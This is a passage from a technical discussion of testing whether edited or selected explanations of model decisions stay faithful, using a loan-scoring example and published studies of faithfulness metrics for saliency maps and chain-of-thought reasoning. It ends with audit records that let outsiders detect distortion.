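Lek and colleagues used another control to check whether an explanation contains information about its own case or only about the general subject. They gave a reader model either the right explanation or the explanation of a closely related text with a different answer. If one text says that Alice lent Bob a book and the other says that Bob lent Alice one, an explanation that mentions only the lending of a book fits both equally well. At the start of training, the correct answer was typically about 1.8 to 3 times as probable with the right explanation as with the related one. After a few hundred rounds, it was 3.3 to 11 times as probable.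 The share of unsupported claims also rose over the same period, so a tester who used only one of these measures would have missed the other change.

### Counting omissions, additions and reversals

To find out what went wrong, which a single distortion score doesn't show, the tester can split the original and edited explanations into claims, match them up and check each one against the model. In the earlier loan example, five factors moved an applicant's risk score from 0.30 to 0.72. Suppose the original explanation described all five correctly, and the edited one reads, "We declined your application because of missed payments, high debt, low savings and unstable income."

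| Factor | Influence on the score | In the edited explanation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | +0.20 | Reason for refusal | Kept |
| Debt | +0.15 | Reason for refusal | Kept |
| Recent job change | +0.12 | Absent | Omission |
| Savings | −0.10 | Reason for refusal | Reversal |
| Short credit history | +0.05 | Absent | Omission |
| Income | None (not an input) | Reason for refusal | Addition |

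The editor omitted two of the five factors, but they account for only 0.17 of the 0.62 in total influence, or 27%. The editor also said that savings added 0.10 when they subtracted 0.10, which affects another 16%. This reversal misleads the reader more than omitting savings would have, because it leaves the reader wrong by 0.20 instead of 0.10.

Weighting by influence does not work for claims that were added to the explanation. The model never received the applicant's income, so income had zero influence, and the claim about it would add nothing to a weighted total, however prominent it was. The tester should report additions separately, in this case as one of the four stated reasons.

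The original may already contain errors. If it had wrongly cited unstable income, the editor would have passed on the error without adding to the distortion, and removing that claim would have been a correction. Checking both versions against the model, and not only against each other, shows whether the editing introduced, kept or removed an error.

For a language model's self-explanation, the tester can measure a cue's influence by sampling many answers with and without the cue in the prompt. Suppose the model answers C 70% of the time with a professor's opinion in the prompt and 10% of the time without it. The claim that the professor influenced the answer then has a weight of 60 percentage points. An editor who deleted the sentence making that claim from a page of reasoning would remove very little text but perhaps the most important claim. For descriptions of activations, deleting claims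 and measuring the reconstruction is too noisy to give reliable weights.

### Checking the judge

Splitting and matching thousands of claims by hand is slow, so testers usually use a language model. They can check its accuracy on edits whose errors they already know. *BUMP* (2022) does this for tests of whether a summary is faithful to an article, which is different from whether an explanation is faithful to a model. It pairs each summary with a version into which a person has introduced an error, and counts how often a test scores the faulty version lower. Testers of explanations could similarly introduce omissions, additions and reversals into some original explanations and paraphrase others without changing their meaning.

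The results also allow a correction:

Actual error rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

If a judge detects 80% of planted reversals, wrongly flags 5% of harmless paraphrases and flags 11% of the real edits, then about 8% of the real edits contain reversals. This estimate assumes that real reversals are as easy to detect as planted ones, so the planted ones should be subtle. Lek and colleagues also made their judge quote the source text whenever it marked a claim as supported or contradicted, which lets a person check its verdicts quickly.

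A judge may be more reliable on some explanations than on others. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026), GPT-4o-mini rated about 1,300 chains of thought that people had labelled faithful or unfaithful. It rated a random unfaithful chain as less faithful than a random faithful one 78% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was 83% for chains with correct answers and 68% for chains with wrong ones. Calling every chain with a wrong answer unfaithful would have scored 70%, although the people who labelled the chains may have known which answers were wrong.

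Best-of-N sampling changes the share of correct answers. In the Math Book experiment, choosing the best of 16 responses raised accuracy from 75% to 94%. A judge that tends to rate chains with wrong answers as unfaithful would rate the selected explanations as more faithful overall even if they were not. Testers can avoid this error by calculating the distortion separately for correct and incorrect answers.

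### Do faithfulness tests work?

The paired design assumes that more faithful explanations get higher scores. Researchers have checked this for many common tests, and the results are discouraging.

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, applied several tests to saliency maps for a small image classifier. One test deletes pixels from most to least important, according to the map, and scores the map higher the more the model's output falls. Another deletes them in the reverse order and scores the map higher the less the output falls. The two tests ranked the saliency methods in roughly opposite orders. Gradient times input and SHAP did best on the first test but worse than a random order of pixels on the second, where an edge detector that ignored the model was among the best.

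The tests also ranked the methods differently from one image to the next. Tomsett and colleagues measured this with a statistic that is 1 if the ranking is the same for every image and 0 if it is random. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable, and the highest value Tomsett and colleagues found was 0.48. But average scores over 10,000 images were very precise. A tester may therefore be able to measure how much an editing procedure distorts explanations on average, but not whether it damaged a particular one.

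Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, measured how often faithfulness tests score a real feature attribution better than random numbers. Across three text datasets and two models, the comprehensiveness test did so about 76% of the time and the sufficiency test about 74%. A test that checks only whether deleting the top word reverses the decision did so 9% of the time, mainly because the decision usually stayed the same in both cases and ties did not count as successes. Some real attributions may be no better than random, so the tests' true success rates could be higher. But an original explanation and a lightly edited one differ much less than a real attribution and random numbers do, so these tests are probably worse at telling them apart.

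For explanations in words, Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, created pairs of models that give the same answer for different reasons. For example, they made one version treat Rihanna as a researcher and another as a lawyer, mostly by stating the false fact in the prompt. Both versions deny that she is a singer, but an explanation that fits one is unfaithful to the other. The table shows how often each of four tests of chain of thought scored the faithful explanation higher. Chance is 50%.

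| Change to the chain of thought | Facts: Qwen | Facts: Gemma | Counting: Qwen | Counting: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut short | 75% | 42% | 47% | 29% |
| Replaced with dots | 82% | 28% | 43% | 27% |
| Mistake inserted | 49% | 41% | 58% | 42% |
| Paraphrased | 56% | 56% | 61% | 58% |

No test beat chance on all four tasks with both models. On factual questions, the dots test worked well for Qwen but ranked the unfaithful explanation higher for Gemma, so a test that has worked on one model may rank explanations in the wrong order on another. Some scores may be low because the attempt to change the model's reasoning failed, particularly on a third task, about analogies, where a check suggested that the model had often not adopted the false facts.

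Tests that give only a pass or a fail did far worse. On factual questions with Qwen, the test that cuts the chain short succeeded 3% of the time when scored only by whether the answer changed, compared with 75% when scored by the change in the answer's probability. Most of these failures were probably ties. In a paired design, a tie counts as zero, which wastes information but does not bias the average. The tester in the loan example could learn more from the same 200 cases by asking observers for probabilities instead of yes-or-no predictions.

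Angdembay and colleagues found that one test of faithfulness tended to rank chains of thought in the wrong order. The test removes each step of a chain and treats large changes in the answer's probability as a sign of faithfulness. Compared with human labels, it gave the more faithful chain the higher score only 35% of the time. They suggest that a model that has solved a problem can work out the answer again when a step is missing, while an argument written to fit a given answer no longer supports it once a step is removed.

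Human labels are weak evidence of faithfulness because the labellers could not see the model's computation. But the test also scored unfaithful explanations above faithful ones on answers that a hint had changed, where the labels did not depend on human judgement. That comparison has a weakness too. The faithful examples all came from problems the model had already solved without a hint, so it would probably solve them again with a step missing. The most likely explanation for both results is that the test measures how much the answer depends on the written text, not whether the text gives the real reasons.

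### When tests disagree about the sign

Tests of explanations often disagree. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) compares two tests of natural-language explanations on about 310 commonsense questions. Averaged over four models, 48% of explanations passed one test and failed the other, about as often as two coin flips would differ. Someone who measures distortion in two ways should therefore expect one measure to sometimes show a gain and the other a loss.

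If either interval includes zero, the two tests may not really disagree. If neither does, the tester can deliberately damage some of the original explanations, for instance by reversing the direction of the strongest reason, and run both tests again. If a test's score does not fall, that test can't be used to tell whether an edit reversed any reasons. AXE, for example, would fail this check because it ignores signs.

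When both tests pass, they probably measure different things, as prediction tests and hint tests do. If an editor deletes the sentence about the professor's opinion and states the remaining reasons more clearly, the explanation could do better on a prediction test and worse on a hint test. The tester should then report both results instead of averaging them, because an average would hide that the edit made the model's answers easier to predict in ordinary cases but removed mention of a cue that affected them.

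If the reader needs a single verdict, the tester should choose the test that suits the explanation's purpose, as Shanklin and colleagues recommend. The tester should make this choice before seeing any results, because choosing afterwards would be another form of selection. For example, if an edit caused no distortion and a provider ran five independent tests, there would be a 12% chance that at least one 95% interval showed an improvement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends using several different tests, treating no single one as authoritative, and reporting where they disagree.

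If no test passes the check with deliberate damage, the tester can't tell whether the distortion made the explanation more or less faithful. The tester can still publish a list of the claims the editor removed, added or changed, which requires only the original and edited texts.

### What an outsider can detect

Someone who sees only the final explanation cannot measure distortion, because they have nothing to compare it with. They may notice a contradiction, or a reason that cannot be right. For example, a rejected loan applicant who never gave the lender any information about income could reasonably question a letter that blamed unstable income. But they cannot tell from the explanation alone whether something was left out, or whether it was the first one written or chosen from 100 candidates.

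An outsider who can run the model can test the final explanation for faithfulness, though this does not show whether an editor made it more or less faithful. If they can also run the explanation method, they can generate their own candidates and see whether the published explanation is unusual among them.

A large collection of published explanations can reveal selection or editing that a single explanation would not. Suppose a model's unedited explanations mention a certain factor 10% of the time, but 50 published ones never mention it. If those 50 cases are similar to the ones behind the 10% figure, the chance of this happening without selection or editing is about 0.5%. An outsider needs the 10% figure to calculate this, and usually only the provider has it.

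These records would make the process checkable:

| Record | What an auditor could do with it |
|---|---|
| Number of candidates, with their texts | Compare the reported explanation with a random candidate |
| Selection rule and the date the provider fixed it | Confirm that the rule picks the reported explanation and that the provider did not choose it afterwards |
| Original text, editing instructions and the editor or model used | Measure the distortion and count omissions, additions and reversals |
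| Every faithfulness test run, including unreported ones | See whether the provider reported only favourable results |

The number of candidates is useful even on its own, because it puts a bound on how much selection is likely to have changed the average explanation. The provider could tell readers in a short note that a language model shortened the explanation, that it was chosen from ten candidates, and that the original is available on request.

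Providers may have good reasons not to publish all the original explanations, such as protecting applicants' data. They could instead give the originals to an auditor in confidence. When they generate each explanation, they could also publish its cryptographic hash, a short code that would no longer match if anyone later altered the text. A hash cannot show that the provider recorded every candidate explanation, so an auditor would still need to rerun the method on some cases and check that its outputs resemble those on file.
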